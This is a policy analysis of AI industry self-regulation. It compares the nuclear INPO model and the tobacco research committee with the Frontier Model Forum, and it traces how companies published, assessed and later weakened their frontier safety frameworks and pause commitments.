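INPO did not have this authority from the start. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and a review by senior executives then gave it more power. Its best-known case began in that period, in December 1984, when its inspectors started reporting pervasive safety problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping at work. The company's leaders lost their jobs in 1988, after the plant's shutdown, partly because of INPO. That change took more than three years, even though INPO had inspectors and grades.

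### Did INPO make reactors safer?

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) was the first detailed account of the system and presents it as a surprising success. Rees also saw why it might be hard to copy. According to King and Lenox, he noted that the nuclear industry had few companies, that government regulation reduced competition between them, and that the NRC stood behind INPO as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

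David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, put numbers on the improvement. They studied unplanned outages at 47 plants from 1976 to 1991. Most such outages begin with an emergency stop, which strains the equipment and gives the safety systems another chance to fail. Their model gives a plant's risk of an unplanned outage, *t* days after a restart, as

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(a + bx)

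Here *h₀* is a pattern common to all plants, *x* stands for circumstances such as the time since the last refuelling, and *a* is a number specific to that plant and period. A fall in *a* means that the plant has become less likely to stop unexpectedly, and that its maintenance schedule doesn't explain the change.

The average risk was 20 percent lower in 1980–85 than before the reforms, and 49 percent lower in 1986–91. The fall was statistically significant at 27 of the 47 plants, and no plant got significantly worse. Most of the improvement came at plants that started with high risks. A body that raised the minimum level of safety would produce this pattern, although some plants probably looked risky in the 1970s by chance and would have improved anyway. The two reactors at Peach Bottom showed no significant improvement.

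The study can't show how much of this INPO achieved, because every utility had joined, leaving no comparison group, and the NRC tightened its own rules and inspections in the same years. For instance, both organisations pushed for better training, and utilities went from 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 to 71 by 1988. David and colleagues describe the reforms as led by the NRC. The nuclear case is therefore good evidence that an industry body and a regulator can improve safety together, but it leaves unclear what the industry body would have done alone.

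### The tobacco industry's research committee

The cigarette industry set up a joint body that was a front. In December 1953, as evidence that smoking causes lung cancer reached the newspapers, the heads of leading American tobacco companies met in New York and sought help from the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. Weeks later they announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in an advertisement, *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*, which ran in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to pay for research into smoking and health, and said they put people's health above every other business consideration.

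The committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, gave grants to scientists at respected universities, and it was hard to see from their publications what was wrong. The proof came from internal papers that the companies had to hand over in lawsuits. In 1972 Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, described a strategy of creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it. Two years later Alexander Spears, a scientist and manager at the cigarette maker Lorillard, wrote that the industry had chosen its joint research for purposes such as public relations and litigation rather than for specific scientific goals. In 2006 federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking, and that the committee had been part of the scheme.

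AI developers are in a different position because several of their leaders publicly warn that their products could cause a catastrophe. They would have little use for a body that cast doubt on the danger. If they wanted a front, it would more likely assure governments that the companies had the danger under control.

The tobacco case shows that useful grants and competent papers are weak evidence of good faith. A sincere safety body would be expected to produce work like the FMF's briefs and the AI Safety Fund's projects, but a clever front might produce it too. Without internal documents, outsiders have to look at what a body requires of its members, and the tobacco committee set no safety standard that a cigarette company could fail.

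### How far the conditions for success hold for AI

Andrew King, who co-wrote the 2000 study of Responsible Care, later said in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes discipline members with an outside threat, such as government regulation, and evaluate compliance impartially. The chemical audits suggest that impartial evaluation achieves little without an outside threat. INPO had both, and some advantages that AI developers only partly share.

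The small number of firms is the point most in AI's favour. Thomas expects even a compulsory body to have perhaps a dozen members. With so few, companies can monitor each other, and a chief executive whose company does badly cannot escape notice. But nuclear utilities could lend each other inspectors because they hardly competed. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and a rival's engineer who spent two weeks inside one of them would learn much that it wants to keep secret. Every nuclear utility also joined INPO within about a year, whereas some serious rivals of the FMF's members still haven't joined after more than three.

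Accidents at reactors and chemical plants are hard to hide, and they frighten the public. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, found that associations impose them only in industries that people distrust or consider inherently unsafe. AI probably fits that description, but harm from AI is harder to trace. If someone plans an attack with a chatbot's help, the police may never learn which model they used. A developer that finds dangerous behaviour in its own tests may be the only one that knows about it.

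AI developers also lack an agreed measure of safe conduct. The nuclear industry and its regulator could count unplanned outages the same way at every plant, year after year. Many AI tests, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, measure what a model can do rather than how well its developer prevents misuse. Models also change within months, so a grade every two years would often apply to a model that had already been replaced. The easy alternative is to check, much as Responsible Care's auditors did, whether a company has a safety framework and follows its own procedures.

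INPO's grades mattered partly because a bad one raised insurance costs. Insurance is unlikely to put as much pressure on AI developers. Private nuclear insurers together offer policies of only $500 million, according to Thomas, and the government provides a further tier because insurers struggle to cover catastrophes. An AI developer might worry more about losing government contracts. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article on self-regulation in AI, proposes that federal agencies reinforce industry standards through benchmarks tied to procurement. That would make membership in a safety body financially valuable, but only to companies that want to sell to the government.

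INPO probably also benefited from working only on nuclear safety. James Ellis, a former head of the institute, listed this focus among five reasons for its success, along with the personal involvement of chief executives. Responsible Care, by contrast, belonged to a trade association originally created to protect its members from harmful regulation. The FMF falls between the two because it works only on safety, but people in policy jobs hold most of its board seats.

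AI developers differ most from the nuclear industry in how little government regulation backs up their self-regulation. No American agency licenses AI models as the NRC licenses reactors, or has inspectors with comparable powers over developers. *Changing Business as Usual* describes how political opposition blocked regulation of toxic coal ash, which electric utilities then managed under a voluntary plan. The EPA stepped back, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

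A regulator also has to be willing to overrule the industry, and critics doubted that even the NRC was. POGO, a group that campaigns against government misconduct, took the title of *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* from a 1987 remark by an NRC official who thought the agency had given in to industry pressure when it did not have to. The NRC still works closely with the industry, and prepared its *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) jointly with INPO. In that report, the country accounts for its nuclear safety to other governments.

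## Did safety practices spread from leading AI developers to slower ones?

Safety frameworks are the easiest practice to trace from one AI developer to the next, because companies publish them with dates. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. Twelve companies had one by March 2025. The number was still twelve in December, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the newest edition of its survey.

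### Who published a framework, and when

All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models. Only nine set capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards), and only eight specify when the company would stop developing a model.

All twelve companies also promised governments to have a framework. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) said that those without a framework had to publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. That August, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) noted that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google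 DeepMind already had detailed policies. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI signed on 7 February 2025, days before the French summit.

Binding law came later. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* counted only three models that met those tests. More models meet them now, and the last column of the table is an estimate of which companies have to comply. The EU's AI Act places separate duties on companies that offer the largest models in Europe, wherever those companies are based.

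| Developer | First safety framework | Joined the FMF | Signed the Seoul commitments | Must publish under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | July 2023 | May 2024 | Almost certainly |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | July 2023 | May 2024 | Almost certainly |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | July 2023 (Google) | May 2024 | Almost certainly |
| Naver (South Korea) | Mid-2024 | No | May 2024 | Depends on model size |
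| Magic (US) | Mid-2024 | No | February 2025 | Probably not |
| Meta | February 2025 | May 2024 | May 2024 | Almost certainly |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | July 2023 | May 2024 | Depends on model size |
| Amazon | February 2025 | May 2024 | May 2024 | Depends on model size |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | No | May 2024 | Almost certainly |
| Cohere (Canada) | February 2025 | No | May 2024 | Probably not |
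| G42 (UAE) | February 2025 | No | May 2024 | Depends on model size |
| Nvidia | By March 2025 | No | February 2025 | Depends on model size |
| Mistral (France) | None | No | May 2024 | Probably not |
| Z.ai, also known as Zhipu (China) | None | No | May 2024 | Probably not |
| MiniMax and 01.AI (China) | None | No | February 2025 | Probably not |
| DeepSeek (China) | None | No | No | Probably not |
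| Alibaba (China) | None | No | No | Depends on model size |

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists the American start-up Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi as signatories without a framework. IBM and Samsung are partial cases, because IBM summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung's framework covers only AI that runs on devices.

### The Chinese developers

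The most recent check on the Chinese companies is the June 2026 *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks. It found no framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, nor at Mistral. An earlier sheet from the institute, *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), had recorded Z.ai's framework as published. METR listed none for the company a month later, so the sheet's entry was probably a mistake.

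Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, have made similar promises at home, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was missing from the second round of those commitments, and that no Chinese company had kept its Seoul promise. But the idea of a framework did reach China. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory, published a detailed one with Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety.

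Companies can also adopt safety practices without a framework. In autumn 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, limits on cyber offence in the Kimi models, and a new safety department at ByteDance. The Future of Life Institute suggests that Chinese companies may publish fewer voluntary commitments partly because they follow the government's lead. At the time of its assessment, though, China had no binding national rule that explicitly addressed risks from frontier models.

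### Outside testing has not spread as far

Letting outsiders test a model before its release is a bigger burden on developers than publishing a framework, because it takes time and shows them an unfinished product. Four developers agreed to such testing at the Bletchley summit in Britain in November 2023. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the British government's testers the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

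Two years later, outside testing was normal among the leading developers. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used three specialist firms, the UK AI Security Institute, and CAISI, the US Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models. The UK institute also tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Google used three outside firms for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Meta named eight for Muse Spark. Meta was late with its framework, but Future of Life Institute records show that it completed its outside tests before the model was widely used inside the company, while OpenAI did not.

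xAI published its framework in the same month as Meta but did not follow it here. Its documentation for Grok 4.1 reports the company's own tests of biological and cyber abilities and names no outside testers. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned none for GLM-5. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral mentioned neither kind of test for the models in the index.

The second practice, outside testing, started with the same companies as the first but spread to fewer companies. All four Frontier Model Forum (FMF) members in the index used outside testers, and the other five companies reported none. METR has piloted risk assessments with five developers, all of them FMF members. This pattern is weaker evidence for the FMF's influence than it appears, because some of the difference must have existed before anyone joined. The Frontier Model Forum entry criteria require applicants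 to show that they support third-party evaluations.

Outsiders also test Chinese models. In July 2025 CAICT, a state-linked research institute, released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and rated nine of them medium-risk. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, most of the institute's reported results are anonymous, so customers can't use them to choose the safer product.

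### Did joining the FMF make companies publish sooner?

Among the 20 companies that signed in Seoul or later, all six FMF members have a safety framework, compared with six of the 14 non-members. This difference is unlikely to be luck, since six companies drawn at random from the 20 would all have a framework only about once in 42 draws. But the FMF admits only companies with a safety record, so its members would probably have adopted frameworks early anyway.

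The order of events is more informative. Anthropic published its framework, which followed METR's idea, two months after the FMF's launch and before the FMF had even announced an executive director, so the FMF can hardly have caused it. OpenAI published its framework three months later. Microsoft, the fourth founder, took a year and a half.

Amazon and Meta are the best test of whether the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) spread safety practices, because they joined later. When they joined, the FMF said that both had a record of building safety measures into their development process. Neither had a safety framework, so the FMF evidently didn't require one. Both published frameworks nine months after joining, but this is at most modest evidence of the FMF's influence. They joined on 20 May 2024, and the next day they signed the Seoul commitments, which included a promise to publish a safety framework.

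Other companies help separate the influence of the Seoul commitments from that of FMF membership. xAI, Cohere and G42 signed in Seoul but never joined the FMF, and they published their frameworks in the same month as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Naver, another non-member, published months before any of those three, as did Magic, which had not yet signed anything. Among the companies without a framework when the Seoul summit opened, FMF members were no quicker than the non-members that eventually published.

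The deadline fits the publication dates much better. Six companies published in February 2025, the month of the French summit, but METR (2025) counted the same twelve companies in March and December. If an industry body had been steadily persuading slower companies, a few more should have published in those nine months. The summits may also have hurried Google DeepMind, which published four days before the Seoul meeting.

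These comparisons rest on very few companies. The six publications in February 2025 are closer to one observation than to six, because a single deadline could have prompted them all. Every FMF member also signed the Seoul commitments, so there is no example of membership without the pledge. The pledge was not enough by itself, since eight of the 20 signatories still lacked a full framework ten months after the deadline.

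### Whose wording did the later frameworks copy?

If the FMF taught companies how to write frameworks, its language should appear in their frameworks. The FMF published an issue brief on the components of frameworks in November 2024, three months before the rush of company frameworks, so the brief could have influenced them.

The clearest borrowing, however, was from individual companies. Microsoft sorts dangerous abilities into low, medium, high and critical levels, as OpenAI did in 2023. Microsoft's critical level for weapons includes a model that helps an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel threat". OpenAI's includes one that enables an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", a phrase already in the first version of its framework. Amazon uses the term "Critical Capability Thresholds", which is very close to Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels" and Anthropic's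 "Capability Thresholds". Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and Amazon in Anthropic, so neither needed an industry body to learn about its partner's practices.

The titles don't show much either. Seven of the nine companies that published after Seoul called their document a framework of some kind. The FMF used that word, but it also appeared in the pledge the companies had signed. Even a phrase that first appeared in an FMF brief would be ambiguous evidence, because the member companies help write the briefs and three of them had frameworks before the brief on components came out.

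The contents give the FMF's supporters a better argument. METR's survey lists nine elements, such as conditions for halting a release and plans for how often to test, and records which frameworks include each one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all nine, but METR first drew up the list from their documents. Among the nine later frameworks, those of Meta and Microsoft also have all nine elements and Amazon's has eight. The six non-members average six, as follows:

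| Non-member | Elements out of nine |
|---|---|
| G42 | 9 |
| Magic | 7 |
| xAI | 6 |
| Naver | 5 |
| Nvidia | 5 |
| Cohere | 4 |

Of the 84 possible groups of three among these nine companies, only four have a total as high as that of the three FMF members. Membership is therefore associated with fuller frameworks, though not with earlier ones. The FMF's workshops and its November brief may well have contributed. Size is another possible reason, since Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have far larger legal and policy departments than Magic or Cohere. G42 included all nine elements without joining, and companies outside the FMF can get help elsewhere. METR, for example, supports developers that are writing a policy and publishes example drafts. The count also measures only whether a framework mentions an element, which is much easier than following it.

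### Staff, customers and coming laws

People also carry practices between companies. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and the two companies published the first two frameworks. At the time of the Seoul summit, xAI had a safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, who also directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. METR observes that xAI's framework relies unusually heavily on numerical benchmarks. xAI's tests for Grok 4.1 include MASK, which Hendrycks's organisation helped create to test whether a model lies under pressure. His involvement seems a likelier origin for xAI's approach than a body the company never joined. However, it is hard to date when people carried practices between companies, and this can't explain why six companies published frameworks in the same month.

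Customers may have influenced what some companies put in their safety frameworks. Cohere sells mainly to businesses, and its framework covers malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination rather than biological weapons. A bank buying a chatbot would ask about the same risks. Customer demand is a weaker explanation for the timing, because businesses did not all start asking about these risks in February 2025.

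No American law required any of the twelve companies to publish when they first did so, but they could see laws coming. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, in 2024 before the governor vetoed it, and the EU was drafting its Code of Practice during the winter when six companies published. A company might reasonably have preferred to write its own framework before a legislature wrote one for it. But the prospect of legislation did not lead Mistral, which is based in the EU, to publish, and companies such as G42 published even though they had less to fear from California.

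Law has probably mattered more for what companies did afterwards. According to the Future of Life Institute, five developers, including xAI, published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Companies also influenced lawmakers. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that legislation now draws on the companies' frameworks. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Code's third draft with company documents and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of its safety measures. A law that draws on existing frameworks can bind slower developers that never wrote one.

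### The FMF's own account, and the companies outside it

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) describes its influence fairly modestly. It says that members share lessons and develop a common understanding of risks, which it passes on to others. When the companies signed in Seoul, its executive director, Chris Meserole, looked forward to working with industry, government and scientists "to turn the commitments into practice". On that account, the commitments came from governments and the FMF helped companies carry them out. The evidence on the frameworks' contents fits this reasonably well. However, the FMF's series of technical reports on frameworks can't have helped with the first versions, because it began only in April 2025.

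The FMF can also pay for work that companies tend to skip. For example, it coordinated and co-funded a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories. The trial tested whether novices did better at laboratory work relevant to a biological threat with AI models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, than with the internet alone. Google used the preliminary results when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro. Such trials are slow and expensive, and none of the nine companies in the 2026 index ran one for the flagship model that the index examined. A shared trial gives every member evidence that it might not have collected alone, regardless of who published a framework first.

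Critics can accept all this and still argue that the FMF hasn't raised the industry's lowest safety standards, because the companies with the weakest practices aren't members. They are right about safety frameworks and outside testing, since Mistral and DeepSeek had neither in mid-2026.

FMF membership is a less reliable guide to how models respond to dangerous questions. The Center for AI Safety tested models on questions from the Virology Capabilities Test that experts thought a model should refuse to answer. Lower scores were better, and 100 was the worst possible. DeepSeek's and Mistral's models both scored 100. Google helped to found the FMF, but its model scored 99.5, while xAI's scored 43.9, almost as good as Anthropic's 42.3.

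Governments have since made more progress with some companies outside the FMF than the FMF has. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Two of the six are not in the FMF, and two FMF members, Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign. The accord centres on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. If xAI keeps to the accord, the president, rather than the company's competitors, will have brought it under outside scrutiny.

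Mistral was not part of that accord. In November it joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in signing the Paris Call for AI Safety, an initiative of French president Emmanuel Macron in which companies promise shutdown mechanisms for their models. CeSIA, a French safety group, objected that the text lacks effective means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Mistral's record gives the complaint some support, since as of June the company had still not published the framework it promised in Seoul two years earlier.

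## Do developers do what their shared standards say?

A developer can publish a safety framework and ignore it, or follow it and achieve little because it demands little. A rating may therefore measure whether a framework exists, how demanding it is, or whether the company acted on it, and the same company can score differently on each. Microsoft's framework has all nine elements that METR looks for, but *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave it 18 percent for how much it commits the company to do. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

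### How much the frameworks promise

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, did that grading. Its researchers scored twelve frameworks from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than wording such as "we may consider". Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

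SaferAI deliberately made its criteria demanding, so the gaps between companies are more informative than the low totals. A company that copied the strongest passage on each criterion from its competitors would score 54 percent, three times the median. It would score 75 percent on governance, where the median is 20 percent. Seven of the twelve frameworks got no points for internal audit, although banks and nuclear operators have long had internal auditors to check how they manage risk.

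The frameworks are clearer about procedure than about limits. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 percent for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. None reached 25 percent for stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they would accept, because they relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable". OpenAI's framework leaves all final decisions to the company's leadership, "including accepting residual risks". A reader knows who will decide, but can't predict the decision or show afterwards that it broke the policy.

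SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24 percent, and discloses this conflict of interest in the study. It also took every text at face value, so the scores reflect how specific and ambitious a company's document is rather than how careful the company is. SaferAI suggests that companies behind the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

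### Checking promises against conduct

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) also tried to check companies' conduct. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* examined the eight commitments that the White House began collecting from companies in July 2023. Seven companies signed that month, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have outsiders attack their models to find flaws, to share information about risks, and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

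Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what sixteen companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored every company, agreed on 76 percent of the answers, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The average company earned 53 percent of the points. All sixteen earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which also helps advertise the models, but eleven earned no points for protecting model weights.

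A company that missed a point may still have kept its promise. The companies had agreed to report publicly on only one of the eight commitments, and describing their security in detail might help thieves. Some points were also easy to earn. Companies that make no images or audio automatically passed the questions on watermarking. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study measures what companies can show they have done. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, since the White House set up no way to check them.

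The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* comes somewhat closer to measuring what companies do. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence from before 3 June 2026. One area covers the tests that companies ran, and another covers how their models behaved, what harm the models caused and how militaries use them. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and three companies failed.

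The experts weighted the indicators as they saw fit and had to assume that the companies' official reports were truthful. Some indicators also reward agreement with the institute more than safety. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence.

### How members of the Frontier Model Forum compare

The table sets the three assessments side by side. A dash means that the assessment did not include the company.

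| Developer | FMF member | White House commitments (end of 2024) | Framework score (2025) | Safety Index (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | Yes | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | Yes | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | Yes | 73% | 18% | – |
| Meta | Yes | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | Yes | 67% | 18% | – |
| IBM | No | 53% | – | – |
| Nvidia | No | 50% | 16% | – |
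| Adobe, Salesforce | No | 50% each | – | – |
| Cohere | No | 43% | 8% | – |
| Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | No | 37% each | – | – |
| Apple | No | 13% | – | – |
| G42 | No | – | 24% | – |
| xAI | No | – | 16% | F |
| Magic | No | – | 11% | – |
| Naver | No | – | 10% | – |
| Z.ai, Alibaba | No | – | – | D− each |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | No | – | – | F each |

Wang and colleagues list Adobe at 36.7 percent, but the averages they report work out only if it scored 50.

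Members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) did better on all three. They averaged 74 percent on the White House commitments, against 41 percent for the other signatories, and 24 percent against 14 percent on frameworks. In the index, where a C is worth 2 and an F is worth 0, they averaged 2.1 against 0.6. Some of the gap on the White House commitments is circular, because Wang and colleagues awarded one of the 30 points largely for belonging to the FMF. Dropping that point narrows the gap from 34 percentage points to 32.

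It is harder to rule out that the better companies were the ones that joined. All six FMF members were among the first seven companies to sign the White House commitments. The seventh, Inflection, never joined the FMF and scored 37 percent, but one company is very little evidence. Wang and colleagues also mention the FMF's technical reports, which are partly meant to help companies keep voluntary commitments, but the FMF's series on frameworks began only after the study period.

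The FMF members' lead on frameworks depends heavily on Anthropic and OpenAI, which wrote theirs before the FMF published any guidance on the subject. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, the members that published later, averaged 19 percent, five points above the non-members. One non-member, G42, scored higher than all three.

In the index, every member got a better grade than every non-member for the tests it ran. But in the area that covers model behaviour and harm, the non-members Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C−, while Meta, a member, got a D−. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an attack test by the research organisation FAR.AI, the safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held while those on Google's and xAI's did not. FMF members test more and write more down, but a customer can't infer from membership that a model's safeguards will work.

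### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic presented its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a public commitment not to train or release models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 it published a third version, which dropped the earlier commitments to pause regardless of what competitors did. Thomas quotes the company's explanation that such commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

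The earlier promise already allowed an exception. In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor had dangerous models without equivalent safeguards, because its own addition to the risk would then be small. The company used much the same reasoning when it dropped the pause commitments nine months later.

Anthropic can make a reasonable case for the change, because the public may be no safer if a careful developer stops and a careless one takes the lead. The company also explained its decision at length, which SaferAI contrasts with revisions that xAI and Google DeepMind made without clear justification.

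But Anthropic's reason would have been just as good when it made the promise. A commitment to pause alone matters only when competitors keep going, so if their progress is grounds for dropping it, it never required much of the company. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a wider problem, a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen them further.

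Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, argued that Anthropic had always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about harm from existing chatbots. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says the company is now dropping its "veneer of safety". If she is right, the change matters less for safety than it seems, because the old policy did not cover most of the harm that was already happening.

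Anthropic still supports a pause in principle. By mid-2026, it and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that each offer depends on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms others can verify. No company offered to pause first, and none specified what would trigger or end a pause.

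### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, a coalition of its critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused Anthropic of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public while racing to build AI that improves itself, and concluded that it "is not a safe AI company". Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) names the Center for AI Safety as the organiser. The centre's own announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says it "joined" the coalition, but the contact addresses on the statement's website are the centre's.

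The signatories disagree about almost everything else in AI. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, campaigners for a halt to AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. The Center for AI Safety criticized Anthropic for the February change to its scaling policy. It also charged that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, and that the company has lobbied to weaken safety bills.

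Anthropic came first or second in all three assessments in the table, so the statement probably isn't a finding that it is less careful than its competitors. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who chair and run the Future of Life Institute, evidently saw no contradiction between the index and the statement. Both signed it, as did David Krueger, one of the seven experts on the index's grading panel. A C+ can be the best grade in the industry and still be poor. The signatories accept that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but single out Anthropic because it sells itself as the safe choice.

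Some of the critics have had ties to a competitor. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has advised xAI, and another signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded it. These ties are a reason to check their claims, but anyone can easily verify the central one by comparing the old policy with the new one.

Anthropic had answered similar criticism two months earlier, after a researcher resigned and accused it of "gambling with our lives". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and its scaling policy. The company also said it was the first to publish such a framework, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. The assessments support both claims. Neither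 claim rebuts the charge that Anthropic weakened its promises, since a company can have the best safeguards in its industry and still promise less than it used to.

### Retreats at OpenAI, Google and xAI

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and that some companies had made their pledges depend on what competitors do. One of its reviewers thought these changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". These three companies and Anthropic had also once banned military uses of their models, but had all gradually reversed that position by 2026.

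According to Thomas, OpenAI also spent less time on safety testing before releases because of the same competitive pressure. He gives no figures and doesn't report OpenAI's side. A company that automates more of its testing can do the same amount in less time. In the 2026 index, OpenAI got the best marks of all nine companies for testing because it ran a broad set of evaluations and used outside testers. The experts still advised it to assess the risks of using a model internally before doing so widely, rather than afterwards. The evidence that OpenAI weakened its pause pledge is stronger than the evidence that its testing got worse.

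When companies were still writing their first frameworks, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed grading the frameworks from A to F to encourage a "race to the top". Google DeepMind and xAI, the two companies that revised their frameworks during SaferAI's study, both lost points for weakening passages.

xAI's draft of February 2025 committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. The final version, published that August, says only that xAI may give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. xAI also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which it had released a month earlier, already exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI may have concluded that the thresholds were badly chosen, but it removed them just when they would have started to matter.

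Under its previous framework, Google DeepMind treated a model as dangerous if it could, for example, double the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024. The new version refers to "substantially accelerating" research and gives no number. It also lets the company justify a release by comparing the added risk with the risk competitors' models already pose, and no longer names the three internal councils that oversaw the policy. The Future of Life Institute, however, credits Google with extending the framework to cover manipulation and misaligned models.

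When companies tie their safety promises to each other's behaviour, one company weakening its safeguards can allow others to do the same. Suppose three developers each promise safeguards at least as good as the weakest of the other two. If one cuts its safeguards from 8 out of 10 to 5, the other two can also drop to 5 without breaking their promises.

Legal penalties may also encourage vaguer promises. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. What counts as a violation is not yet clear, but a company worried about fines has a reason to replace "will" with "may" in its framework.

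### What the Frontier Model Forum did

None of these accounts mentions the FMF issuing a public finding or censure, or expelling a member, over Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's testing or Google's revision. The FMF had not expelled any of the three companies by June 2026, when its executive director still listed them as members. It may have objected privately without outsiders knowing.

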